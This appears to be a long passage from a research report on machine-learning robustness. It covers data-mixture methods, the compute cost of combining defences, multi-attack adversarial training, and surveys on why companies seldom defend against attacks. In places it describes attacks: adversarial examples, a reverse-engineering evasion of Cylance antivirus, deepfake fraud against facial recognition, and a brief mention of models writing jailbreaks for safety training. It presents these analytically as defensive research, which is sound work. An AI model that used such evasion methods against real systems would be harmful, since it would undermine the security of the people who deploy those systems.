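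DoReMi's two small runs took 8% of the computation of the large one. On the Pile, a public collection with 22 sources, DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points. The large model needed 75,000 steps instead of 200,000 to reach the accuracy achieved with the usual mix. Including the small runs, that is about 46% of the original computation. Predictions improved for all 22 sources, even those whose share was cut.

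Other results in the same paper are less impressive. On a second collection with only eight sources, one round of DoReMi did about as well as equal shares, and it needed a second round to match proportions tuned on the test tasks. A proxy with a billion weights chose a quite different mix from the small proxy, and the 8-billion-weight model trained on that mix was worse than the one trained on the small proxy's. The larger proxy also predicted text less well than an ordinary model of its size on all 22 sources, so Group DRO produced a poor language model, although the mix it chose was still useful.

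### Later evidence on DoReMi

Independent tests have been less favourable. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compared mixing methods on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million weights. None of the existing methods, including DoReMi, consistently beat equal shares of each source, which need no extra runs. One likely weakness of DoReMi is that its update treats each source separately, as if training on books had no effect on predicting Wikipedia.

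Two comparisons found small gains from DoReMi. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), a small model averaged 36.5% over nine tasks with DoReMi and 35.4% with equal shares, while the paper's own method reached 37.9%. *DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi beat the natural proportions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but its best score was 25.97%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the result is almost no evidence of which mix is better.

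The Allen Institute for AI chose another approach for Olmo 3, its open family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe training many tiny models on different data mixes, fitting a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and picking the mix with the best predicted average over 52 tasks. They consider this type of method simpler to implement than DoReMi. It takes about three tiny runs per data source, or 75 for 24 sources. If training length grows in proportion to model size, 75 runs of a 30-million-weight model take about 7% of the computation needed to train a 1-billion-weight model once, close to DoReMi's 8%.

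Sources also change during development, and each change can require a new search. Over five such changes, the Olmix team reused the proportions of unaffected sources. The resulting mix did 11.6% better on the test tasks than natural proportions. That was 95% of the gain from a full new search after every change, with 74% fewer tiny runs. Choosing the mix carefully is therefore worthwhile, but this gain came from optimising an average rather than the worst case.

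Any search on small models can give a source a larger share of the mixture than it can supply in a full run without heavy repetition. Suppose a source has a billion tokens and the search gives it a 5% share. A small run of 3 billion tokens uses 150 million of them and repeats none, but a full run of a trillion tokens would go through the source 50 times. Earlier work cited by the Olmix team found little harm from up to four repetitions, so their method limits repetition. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this difference in repetition between small and large runs as the reason mixture experiments fail to scale.

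A newer use of the worst-case approach is in robotics, where training data also comes from several sources. *ProMix* (2026) uses a 15-million-weight model to search for the data mix, and reports relative gains of 7.3% to 11.4% over equal shares at three model sizes. The search takes 11 GPU-hours whatever the size of the final model. Searching with the final model itself would take 16 GPU-hours at 50 million weights and 192 at 7 billion, so the small search saves much more compute when the final model is large.

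## What happens when the techniques are combined?

Combining robustness techniques often multiplies the computation required, and the combined benefit is rarely as large as the sum of the separate benefits. Adversarially training an ensemble of four models takes 36 times as much computation as training one ordinary model. Two techniques tend to work well together when they address different failures or when one removes a weakness that limits the other. The best pairs also add little computation. Techniques interfere with each other when both correct the same fault or when they need the network to rely on different features.

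### Costs that multiply

Suppose a team wants the imaginary classifier to resist attacks and to have the more reliable confidence of an ensemble. Adversarially training one network with TRADES takes 9 training units. An ensemble of four needs four such networks, each trained on its own attacks, so training takes 36 units and each prediction takes 4 serving units. The table gives the combined training and serving totals in training units.

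| Classifier | Training alone | Total at 346 million queries | Total at 34.6 billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| Adversarial training | 9 | 10 | 109 |
| Ensemble of four | 4 | 8 | 404 |
| Both | 36 | 40 | 436 |

Adding adversarial training to an existing ensemble at the higher volume would raise a team's costs by only 8%, while turning a single adversarially trained network into an ensemble would quadruple them at either volume.

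Some techniques hardly change the total. Group DRO adds less than 5%, which would raise the 36 units to at most 37.8. AugMix's consistency term adds much more, because it needs three versions of each picture. If the trainer attacks all three, the 36 units become 108. Stickland and Murray left this term out when they trained a BatchEnsemble of four members with AugMix. Each picture already went through the network as four copies, and the term would have doubled or tripled that number.

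The team also has to find out which combination works. Four techniques that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the costs multiply throughout, training every combination once takes

(1 + 3) × (1 + 4) × (1 + 9) × (1 + 1.05) = 410 units

In each bracket, the 1 stands for leaving a technique out, and the second number is the technique's training multiple. From left to right, the techniques are AugMix, an ensemble of four, adversarial training and group DRO. Reusing each single network as the first member of the matching ensemble lowers the total to 328. If an ordinary run takes a day, that is still most of a year on the same hardware, before any tuning. If each technique could be used at three strengths or left out, there would be 256 combinations.

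Testing each technique alone takes only about 18 units, including the ordinary run. But this shortcut works only if a technique has the same effect alone as it does combined with others, and the experiments below show that it often doesn't.

### Mixup and ensembles

Mixup and ensembles each raise accuracy and can reduce the overconfidence of a single network. Wen and colleagues found that combining them raised accuracy further but made the ensemble underconfident.

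A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. Suppose one member of an ensemble gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 60%. Their confidences, 90% and 60%, average 75%, but the ensemble averages their probabilities for each class and gives "cat" only 65%. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed its members' average confidence, and it is lower whenever the members favour different classes. Averaging usually also raises accuracy. The lower confidence is useful if the members are overconfident.

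Mixup also lowers confidence, because its blended labels train a network to give less extreme answers, even for unblended pictures. The ensemble's members may then be underconfident even before averaging. Suppose the members are right 96% of the time with an average confidence of 93%. If averaging raises accuracy to 97% and lowers confidence to 91%, the gap between accuracy and confidence doubles from 3 points to 6.

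Wen and colleagues measured the effect with four-member BatchEnsembles, using a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. "Gap" is the typical difference between confidence and accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 gap | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 96.2% | 1.8% | 77.0% | 2.0% |
| With Mixup | 97.0% | 6.4% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
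| With corrected Mixup | 96.9% | 1.2% | 77.4% | 1.5% |

Mixup more than tripled the gap on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 2.8% to 9.7% on CIFAR-100. The harm on ImageNet was only 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence for serious harm therefore comes from the two CIFAR datasets, which consist of tiny images.

The researchers tested their explanation with label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct class to the others without changing the image. This also worsened the calibration of ensembles, especially when it moved 20% of the probability or more, so soft labels alone are enough to cause the problem.

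The correction applies Mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After each pass through the data, the program identifies these classes for the next pass by comparing accuracy and confidence for every class on held-out pictures. On CIFAR-10, cats and dogs got Mixup in more than 80% of passes, and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The check used 2,500 pictures, so it added less than 2% to the computation, but those pictures could no longer be used for training.

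The correction works less well for a deep ensemble of four separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Mixup raised that ensemble's gap from 0.8% to 6.2%, and the correction lowered it only to 1.9%. A team that cares mainly about calibration on ordinary pictures would do better to leave Mixup out.

Mixup did help on corrupted pictures, however, because networks are usually overconfident on them. It lowered the BatchEnsemble's calibration gap on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 12.9% to 9.3% and raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.0%. How well calibrated the combination is in use therefore depends on how many of the pictures are corrupted.

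AugMix should be safer to combine with an ensemble, since it alters pictures without softening their labels. On CIFAR-10, it raised the deep ensemble's accuracy from 96.7% to 97.4% on ordinary pictures and from 76.8% to 89.5% on corrupted ones, while the calibration gap on ordinary pictures fell from 0.8% to 0.6%. Wen and colleagues conclude that AugMix combines with ensembles without harming calibration, but their CIFAR-100 results are less clear. There, AugMix raised the deep ensemble's gap on ordinary pictures from 2.1% to 5.1%, an increase that soft labels can't explain.

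Stickland and Murray also got good results from combining AugMix with an ensemble. A single network trained with their version of AugMix had an error of 3.98% on CIFAR-10. A BatchEnsemble of four members lowered the error to 3.40%, and adding small adversarial changes to the training pictures lowered it to 3.13%. Giving each member a different strength of augmentation, which takes no extra computation, slightly improved calibration on corrupted pictures but had no clear effect on accuracy.

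### Robust overfitting and its repair

Adversarial training can overfit, which data augmentation ought to fix. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Shortly after the first reduction, the network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test pictures. The rest of the training used more computation but raised that figure to 51.4%.

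In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this happens even with a strong training attack. Clean accuracy keeps rising, so a team that tracks only clean accuracy won't notice the problem.

The simplest fix is early stopping. The team regularly tests the model with a strong attack, as it would to guard against a collapse, and keeps the weights that resist best. Testing on 1,024 pictures after every pass through the training data adds about 6% to the computation of TRADES on CIFAR-10, but the team saves more than that if it can end the run early.

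Data augmentation usually reduces overfitting in ordinary training, so researchers expected it to help here too. Three teams tried and found that nothing beyond simple shifts of the picture did better than early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation did help once they added weight averaging. Their version averages the weights over a single run instead of combining several fine-tuned models. After every update, the program computes

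θ′ ← τ × θ′ + (1 − τ) × θ

Here θ is the current set of weights and θ′ is the running average, which becomes the finished model. With τ = 0.999, the average mostly reflects roughly the last thousand updates, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10 at the paper's batch size. Updating the average takes almost no computation.

The team trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with TRADES and attacked them at 8/255. CutMix replaces part of one picture with part of another.

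| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | Robust accuracy with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random shifts | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

The figure for CutMix without averaging is inferred from the gain the team reports for a pair of such networks. If it is right, replacing random shifts with CutMix lowers robust accuracy by about a point, and adding averaging to random shifts raises it by less than a point. Making both changes raises it by almost four points. A team that tested each change separately would probably have rejected CutMix and considered averaging barely worth adding.

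Rebuffi and colleagues explain the result by treating the average as an ensemble of snapshots from one run. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With random shifts, robust overfitting makes the later snapshots worse, and including them makes the average worse. Robust accuracy stays level with CutMix after the learning rate falls. When the team compared three snapshots from a CutMix run on 10,000 test pictures, each made about 888 mistakes that the other two did not make.

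The explanation fits CutMix and random shifts, but not the first row of the table. Networks trained without augmentation should overfit badly, yet averaging helped them most, by 7.5 points. Averaging probably has another benefit, such as smoothing out the effects of individual updates.

Averaging one network's weights also worked better than averaging two networks' predictions. A single CutMix network with averaged weights reached 57.5%, compared with 56.35% for an ensemble of two separate CutMix networks. For the imaginary classifier, the ensemble would take 18 training units and 2 serving units, while the single network would take 9 training units and 1 serving unit.

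The gain from CutMix depends on the network and the data. With a small ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.6%. With WideResNets, it raised both. On photographs of house numbers, robust accuracy rose by only half a point, probably because these photographs often contain several digits and a pasted patch can add another.

Even with averaging, Mixup improved on random shifts by only 0.9 points, and it worked best when the blended images stayed close to the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, whereas CutMix leaves the detail inside each patch intact. The best augmentation for ordinary training may therefore be a poor choice for adversarial training.

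Augmentation may also give a little protection that robust accuracy doesn't measure. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) point out that a defence could remove 99% of the harmful changes around every picture and still have a robust accuracy of zero. They instead restricted the attack to part of the permitted range and measured how large that part had to be before the attack succeeded. By this measure, augmentation made harmful changes rarer even without adversarial training. That might help against an unskilled attacker, but one who can search the whole range would still find a change that works.

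### Pairs of augmentations

Combining two kinds of augmentation needs little extra computation if each picture still goes through the network once. Yoo and Yoon tried three pairs. Their theory is that some altered pictures should stay close to the originals, so they expected AugMix to improve DeepAugment and StyleAug, but expected DeepAugment and StyleAug to add little to each other. The table gives the error on corrupted pictures.

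| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 15.2% | 42.6% |
| DeepAugment | 31.9% | 62.3% |
| StyleAug | 30.5% | 70.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 15.0% | 43.5% |
| StyleAug and AugMix | 19.0% | 49.1% |
| DeepAugment and StyleAug | 24.8% | 53.5% |

Yoo and Yoon report that adding AugMix to DeepAugment or StyleAug greatly reduces error, while DeepAugment and StyleAug add little to each other. But compared with using AugMix alone, adding DeepAugment makes almost no difference and adding StyleAug makes the network worse. AugMix alone would be the sensible choice on these data.

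The results are stronger than their second claim suggests. DeepAugment and StyleAug together had a lower error than ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although neither method helped much alone. The pair beat the better single method by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on CIFAR-100. Closeness to the original pictures therefore doesn't reliably predict which pairs will work.

DeepAugment combines better with AugMix on ImageNet, where Mintun and colleagues found a clearly lower error on corrupted pictures with both methods than with AugMix alone. A pair that works well on one data set may not work well on another.

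Yoo and Yoon also added AugMix to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the error on corrupted pictures from 24.1% to 15.4%, about the same as with AugMix alone. The error under an attack at 8/255 rose from 94.6% to 98.4%, so the network lost most of what little resistance to attack it had. But the researchers used a single-step training attack, and even without AugMix the network was right on only 5.4% of attacked pictures. The experiment therefore can't show how AugMix would affect a network with good robust accuracy.

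### Several kinds of attack at once

Adversarial training normally covers one kind of change, and attackers can choose another. Researchers distinguish three common limits by the way they measure the size of a change:

- The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value, as in the budget of 8/255.
- The ℓ₂ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ₁ limit caps the sum of the changes, so an attacker can alter a few pixels drastically.

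The strictest score, called union accuracy, counts a picture as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all three kinds of attack. It can't be higher than the lowest of the three separate scores, and it can be much lower. If two attacks each fool a network on 40% of pictures, accuracy against both is 60% if they fool it on the same pictures and 20% if they fool it on entirely different ones.

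In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one kind of change must reduce robustness to another. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, with one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones, can illustrate why. An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the average of the weak features but hardly affects the reliable one. An ℓ₁ attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can flip the reliable feature from 1 to −1, but spreading that change over the weak features would move their average by only 0.0002.

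A classifier that relies on the weak features withstands the ℓ₁ attack but fails under the ℓ∞ attack, and the reverse is true of one that uses the reliable feature. Under either attack, the reliable feature indicates one class and the weak features indicate the other, and the classifier has no way to determine which the attacker has changed. If it chooses between them at random, it is right about half the time.

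Tramèr and Boneh found similar conflicts on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Networks trained against several attacks were less robust to each than networks trained against that attack alone. On handwritten digits, training against all three kinds of attack gave a robust accuracy of only 50%, partly because of the conflict and partly because the networks had learned to produce misleading gradients. These gradients weakened the attacks used in training without making the networks safer.

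The budgets also affect how much the kinds conflict. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty on the network's weights to an existing defence, reports the best union accuracy so far for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. The easier set allows 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ₂ and 12 for ℓ₁, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 gives an ℓ₂ size of about 0.43, within the ℓ₂ budget. A network that withstood every permitted ℓ₂ change would therefore also withstand every permitted ℓ∞ change.

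The harder set allows changes of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1.5 in ℓ₂ and 12 in ℓ₁. A full ℓ∞ change has an ℓ₂ size of about 1.74 and an ℓ₁ size of about 96, so it exceeds both other budgets. The ℓ₁ budget lets an attacker turn four black pixels white, which exceeds the ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ budgets. Resisting one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another, so the network has to learn to resist all three.

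Attackers can also use fog, blur, compression and other visible changes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, considered 21 types of attack, including ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ attacks. They took a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted ℓ∞ attacks, trained it for three more passes against a single type, and measured how its robustness to each type changed. Training against ℓ∞, ℓ₂ or ℓ₁ attacks made the network more robust to most of the visible changes, but training against most of the visible changes made it less robust to ℓ∞, ℓ₂ and ℓ₁ attacks.

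The changes in robust accuracy across all the tested pairs added up to −0.355, or −35.5 points if 1 stands for 100%. This sum includes the effect of training against each attack on robustness to that same attack, which should be positive. The average loss per pair is small, but training against one type of attack after another doesn't accumulate the benefits of each, because the network tends to lose its resistance to earlier attacks as it learns to resist later ones.

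Training against every type at each update avoids this but takes far more computation. If each attack needed ten steps, training on all 21 versions of a picture would take 21 × 23 = 483 units of computation, 161 times an ordinary update. Picking one type for each update takes 23 units, however many types there are. Random picks can favour one type for too long, so Wang and colleagues choose types by a score:

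score = exp(α × R) + √(2 × ln N / n)

R measures how much training on this attack type has recently reduced the loss for it and for other types, and α sets how much R matters. N is the number of updates so far, and n is the number that used this type. The program is more likely to pick types with high scores. The second term raises the scores of types that have been used less. After 210 updates, this term is about 1.03 for a type used 10 times and 0.52 for one used 40 times. The researchers report better overall robustness than with earlier sampling methods, using little computation. But better sampling can't remove a conflict between attack types.

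### What the benchmark leaders combine

Leading entries on robustness benchmarks nearly always combine several techniques, which is the best evidence that combinations can work. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using TRADES, CutMix, weight averaging, early stopping and a network with 267 million weights.

An earlier version of their research, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), also added pictures from a generator that had seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. It reports how much each addition contributed:

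| Added to the previous best method | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.14% | – |
| CutMix | 60.07% | 2.93 points |
| Generated pictures | 63.58% | 6.44 points |
| Both | 64.20% | 7.06 points |

If the two gains had added up, the total would have been 9.37 points, but CutMix contributed only 0.62 points once the training set included generated pictures. Both additions make up for a shortage of varied training pictures, so the second adds less. CutMix takes so little computation that the team could reasonably keep it anyway. An ensemble with the same gain would be much harder to justify because it takes more computation.

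These recipes combine adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute, with several techniques that take little. They produce a single network, so the imaginary classifier would still take 9 training units and 1 serving unit, plus whatever the generator needs. The later CIFAR-10 records use the same approach with far more generated pictures, and MeanSparse also adds an adjustment after training.

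The leaderboard entries show that several techniques can work together against one kind of attack. Their scores at 8/255 don't show how well the same networks would handle fog, unfamiliar cameras or an ℓ₁ attack, so they are weak evidence that one model can have every kind of robustness at once. Recipes with this many parts can also be hard to reproduce. If the 63.58% in the table is the result that Debenedetti and colleagues failed to reproduce, as the matching number suggests, their shortfall was larger than the gain from CutMix.

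## How do practitioners decide which techniques to use?

Developers of large models often combine several robustness techniques, but mostly ones that add little cost. Few companies in published surveys train their models against attacks. The surveys suggest three reasons: many practitioners don't know how such attacks work, employers seldom make anyone responsible for stopping them, and for many products the defence would probably cost more than it saves.

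### What published recipes include

Five well-known technical reports from 2025 show that engineers combine techniques. DINOv3, Meta's general-purpose image network, learns from several crops of each picture and uses a running average of its own weights as a teacher. YOLOv12, which locates objects in pictures, trains on mosaics of several photographs and on Mixup-style blends. Google used distillation from a larger model and weight averaging for Gemma 3, a family of open language models. Alibaba's Qwen team also used distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models, and used small trial models to help choose the mix of training text. Moonshot AI had a language model rephrase training passages for Kimi K2, and used an attacking model to write jailbreaks for its safety training.

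Most of these methods are forms of augmentation or low-compute relatives of ensembles. Kimi K2 is the clearest case of adversarial training among the five, and none of the reports is known for worst-case optimisation. We would expect this pattern if combining techniques multiplies their compute requirements, since low-compute methods hardly change the total. But developers may have used techniques they didn't report, and five prominent reports can't represent the whole industry.

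### Who took part in the surveys

Most companies build much smaller models than these, or buy them. Four studies give some idea of how such companies deal with attacks:

- Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of these, 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government.
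- Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners, whom they found through personal contacts and online communities.
- Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited through a freelancing website and didn't mention security in the advertisement.
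- Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, gave a ten-minute survey to 12 professionals and two hacking exercises to 15 students.

The 2026 study is the weakest of the four. Its professionals and students answered different questions, so it allows little comparison between industry and academia, and some of the professionals were recruited through a 2023 conference.

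### Many practitioners don't know the attacks

Only 5 of the 28 organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had never heard of such attacks. In Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire, 82% of participants said they knew about machine learning, but only 29% said they knew about attacks on it. The 29% may be too high for the profession as a whole, because some people saw the questionnaire and declined to take part, feeling that they knew too little or that the topic didn't concern them.

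Some practitioners who knew about the attacks misunderstood them. An attacker can often find an adversarial example just by sending queries to a model and studying the answers. But one of Mink and colleagues' participants, whose company let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems. Many security analysts in the 2020 study wrongly assumed that popular programming libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against attacks, because large companies had released them.

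University courses seem to have helped little. Three of Mink and colleagues' participants had encountered the subject in one, and each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a specific defence. Participants said they would look for ready-made defences in the libraries they already used, but none knew of any such tool. Toolkits for testing models against attacks already existed when the interviews took place in 2020.

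Kakkad and colleagues report that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This would fit the other studies, but Kakkad and colleagues ran six statistical tests on data from 12 people, so some of the apparent links could easily be due to chance.

Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why so few practitioners use defences. About half of Mink and colleagues' participants had heard of attacks on machine learning, but only one of the 21 had put a defence in place.

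### Employers seldom reward the work

That one exception worked in military intelligence, where attacks were a routine concern. This participant was also the only one who could recall an assignment that required thinking about attacks on models, and the only one with colleagues who specialised in them. Even there, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it.

Elsewhere, usually nobody was responsible for the work. One participant told Mink and colleagues, "There's no person as such, responsible for the security." Others assumed that the security team, the web developers or the company's owner would handle it. The security team often had no contact with the people building models. Data engineers didn't know how colleagues would use the data they collected, and data scientists didn't know what checks the data had been through.

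The technical defences are also hard to assign to one team. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, divide them by the point of attack. Software developers can filter inputs, network specialists can protect the connection to the model, and data scientists can change the training. Adversarial training falls to the data scientists, whose managers usually judge them on accuracy and deadlines. One of Mink and colleagues' participants said that short project schedules left no time or energy to develop defences.

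Only 6 of the 28 organisations in the 2020 study were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large companies or government bodies. Ten of the 28 bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. This may be a sensible division of labour, because a provider can spread the cost of a defence over many customers, but it fails if the provider assumes the customers are protecting themselves.

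### Some doubt that the defence is worth its cost

Half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely, while 17% thought it likely or very likely. Those who dismissed attacks on a model's inputs usually said that outsiders couldn't reach the inputs (11 replies), that the attack didn't apply to their product (10) or that nobody had a motive (7).

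Their experience partly supported this view. Twenty-four of the 139 had seen someone get around an AI system, but only five described something that was clearly an attack on machine learning. Three of those cases involved altered inputs. Two of these concerned self-driving vehicles, and in both the participants doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. The other two cases involved tampering with training. In one, data labellers who feared losing their jobs to automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

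The count of five attacks among 139 people may be too low, because companies rarely look for them. None of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored their models for attacks. A drop in accuracy might reveal an attack that damages the whole model, but a few altered inputs among millions would hardly change average accuracy.

Some organisations also worry more about attacks that adversarial training doesn't address. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, ten chose data poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. A company that fears poisoned data would do better to check where its data comes from than to use adversarial training.

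The expected loss of accuracy also discourages practitioners. Roughly two-thirds of the 12 professionals in the 2026 survey thought that security measures would affect accuracy more than speed or overall performance. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study who worked with financial models said that the bank's priority was accuracy and that the security staff would have to adapt. Another would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the project. The participant in military intelligence also put the cost of adequate expertise at millions of dollars a year.

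Even practitioners willing to adopt a defence may struggle to judge how useful it is. Some methods provide a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Cullen et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for comparing these methods, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more security than they get.

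The three explanations are hard to separate. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more protective measures in place if they had experienced an incident, expected to become a target or had used machine learning for longer. This looks like a response to costs and benefits, but people also learn about attacks from an incident, and managers then have a reason to act. The measures included documentation and incident plans, so the result doesn't show who used adversarial training. Practitioners who misunderstand an attack also can't judge reliably whether a defence is worth using.

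### Few studies cover natural shift

Siva Kumar and colleagues deliberately left out corruption and distribution shift, and the other three studies also focus on attacks. The four studies therefore can't explain why a team doesn't use an ensemble to handle fog or group DRO to handle rare groups.

The closest evidence comes from *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), for which Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in use. The interviews took place in the 2021–2022 academic year, and the engineers worked on products such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and financial systems. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the research, called an earlier version of this work possibly the closest thing to a study of how practitioners handle robustness.

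These engineers mostly dealt with change after it appeared. They regularly retrained models on recent data, released new versions to a growing share of users, and watched for problems, with some taking turns on call. They added hand-written rules to block wrong outputs and kept several test sets up to date to cover important groups of users. To get a better model, they preferred improving the data to changing the model's design.

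Retraining can take a lot of computation. Retraining the imaginary classifier every month takes 12 training units a year, more than a single run of adversarial training with TRADES takes. But the team can reuse its existing program and doesn't have to guess in advance what will change. The weakness is the delay between a change and the next training run. If a hospital changes its equipment in March and the next run is in June, patients get less accurate results for three months unless someone notices sooner.

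The surveys can't show what share of companies uses each technique or whether practice has improved since 2020, because their samples (28 organisations, 139 questionnaire participants, 21 interviewees and 12 professionals) weren't random and the studies measured different things. Mink and colleagues say they were looking for obstacles, not measuring how common each one is. Most of the answers date from before companies widely used language models that can browse the web and take actions.

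### The argument that most companies don't need robust models

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that many companies are right to skip adversarial training. They think attacks on most models are unlikely, and that a company can often reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model.

Their calculation compares the expected cost of mistakes per prediction:

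ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. The cost of an ordinary mistake is cₙ, and the cost of a successful attack is cₐ. The formulas assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones.

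If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the two totals are equal when z = A × p. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, a robust model can be at most 0.95 points less accurate, or 94.05% accurate, to be worth using, even if it takes nothing extra to train.

The assumptions favour the robust model. By this formula, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard breaks even when 16% of inputs are attacked, but using its measured robust accuracy raises that to 26%. Real defences are therefore even harder to justify than the formula implies when all mistakes are equally harmful.

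However, Raff and colleagues probably overstate how much computation robust training takes. They write that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train, but the usual multiple is eight or nine for the same network and length of training. Their argument is stronger where it relies on lost accuracy and the low chance of an attack.

That chance depends largely on what the attacker knows. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks succeeded every time with full knowledge of the model, but at most 33% of the time with realistic, incomplete knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge has usually broken into the company already and may have easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who can secretly alter a medical scan could probably change the patient's record instead.

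The preprint also lists ways to make attacks on inputs harder without changing how the model learns. A company can require users to register with a credit card, add handwritten rules, or retrain often so that an attack designed for the old model stops working. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions to estimate how common attacks are. Each of these measures has drawbacks. For example, registration annoys honest customers, and checking predictions takes staff time.

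### Attackers with a strong motive

The argument is easiest to challenge where attackers have a lot to gain. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that others had described as real-world attacks or threats, and recommended robust models as part of the answer in two of them.

One of the two was Cylance, an antivirus program that used machine learning to detect malicious files and a list of trusted programs to avoid false alarms. Researchers reverse-engineered the product, found text that the list treated as a sign of safety and added it to malicious files, which Cylance then classified as harmless. Registration wouldn't have helped, because any home user could buy the program and study it without the company seeing any queries. Raff and colleagues considered robust methods one of the few workable defences, and reported that the company used them as part of its response.

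CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that hardening an antivirus model against deceptive files makes it worse at detecting new malware. Whenever the threats change, the defender has to weigh the risk of being deceived against the risk of missing new malware again.

In a second case, the attackers were equally motivated but the solution was different. Fraudsters used stolen photographs and computer-generated video to fool a Chinese government tax office's facial recognition system, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Adversarial training against small pixel changes would probably have done nothing, since the attackers presented a whole false face. Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key to sign invoices, which would protect the payments even if the facial recognition failed.

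These cases suggest that even when an attacker has a strong motive, the choice to use robust training should depend on whether the attacker can study the model freely and whether another check can catch the mistake. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. Developers of widely used language models belong to the last group, so OpenAI's heavy spending on GPT-Red is consistent with their argument. Raff and colleagues also expect the balance to change, because attacking the model may become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security. They therefore advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

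### A break-even example

A technique pays if the expected loss it prevents is larger than its cost. For adversarial training over one year, that means

N × p × s × cₐ > D + N × (1 − p) × z × cₙ

where N is the number of predictions, s is the drop in the attack success rate, and D is the extra spending on training, staff and testing. The other symbols are the same as before.

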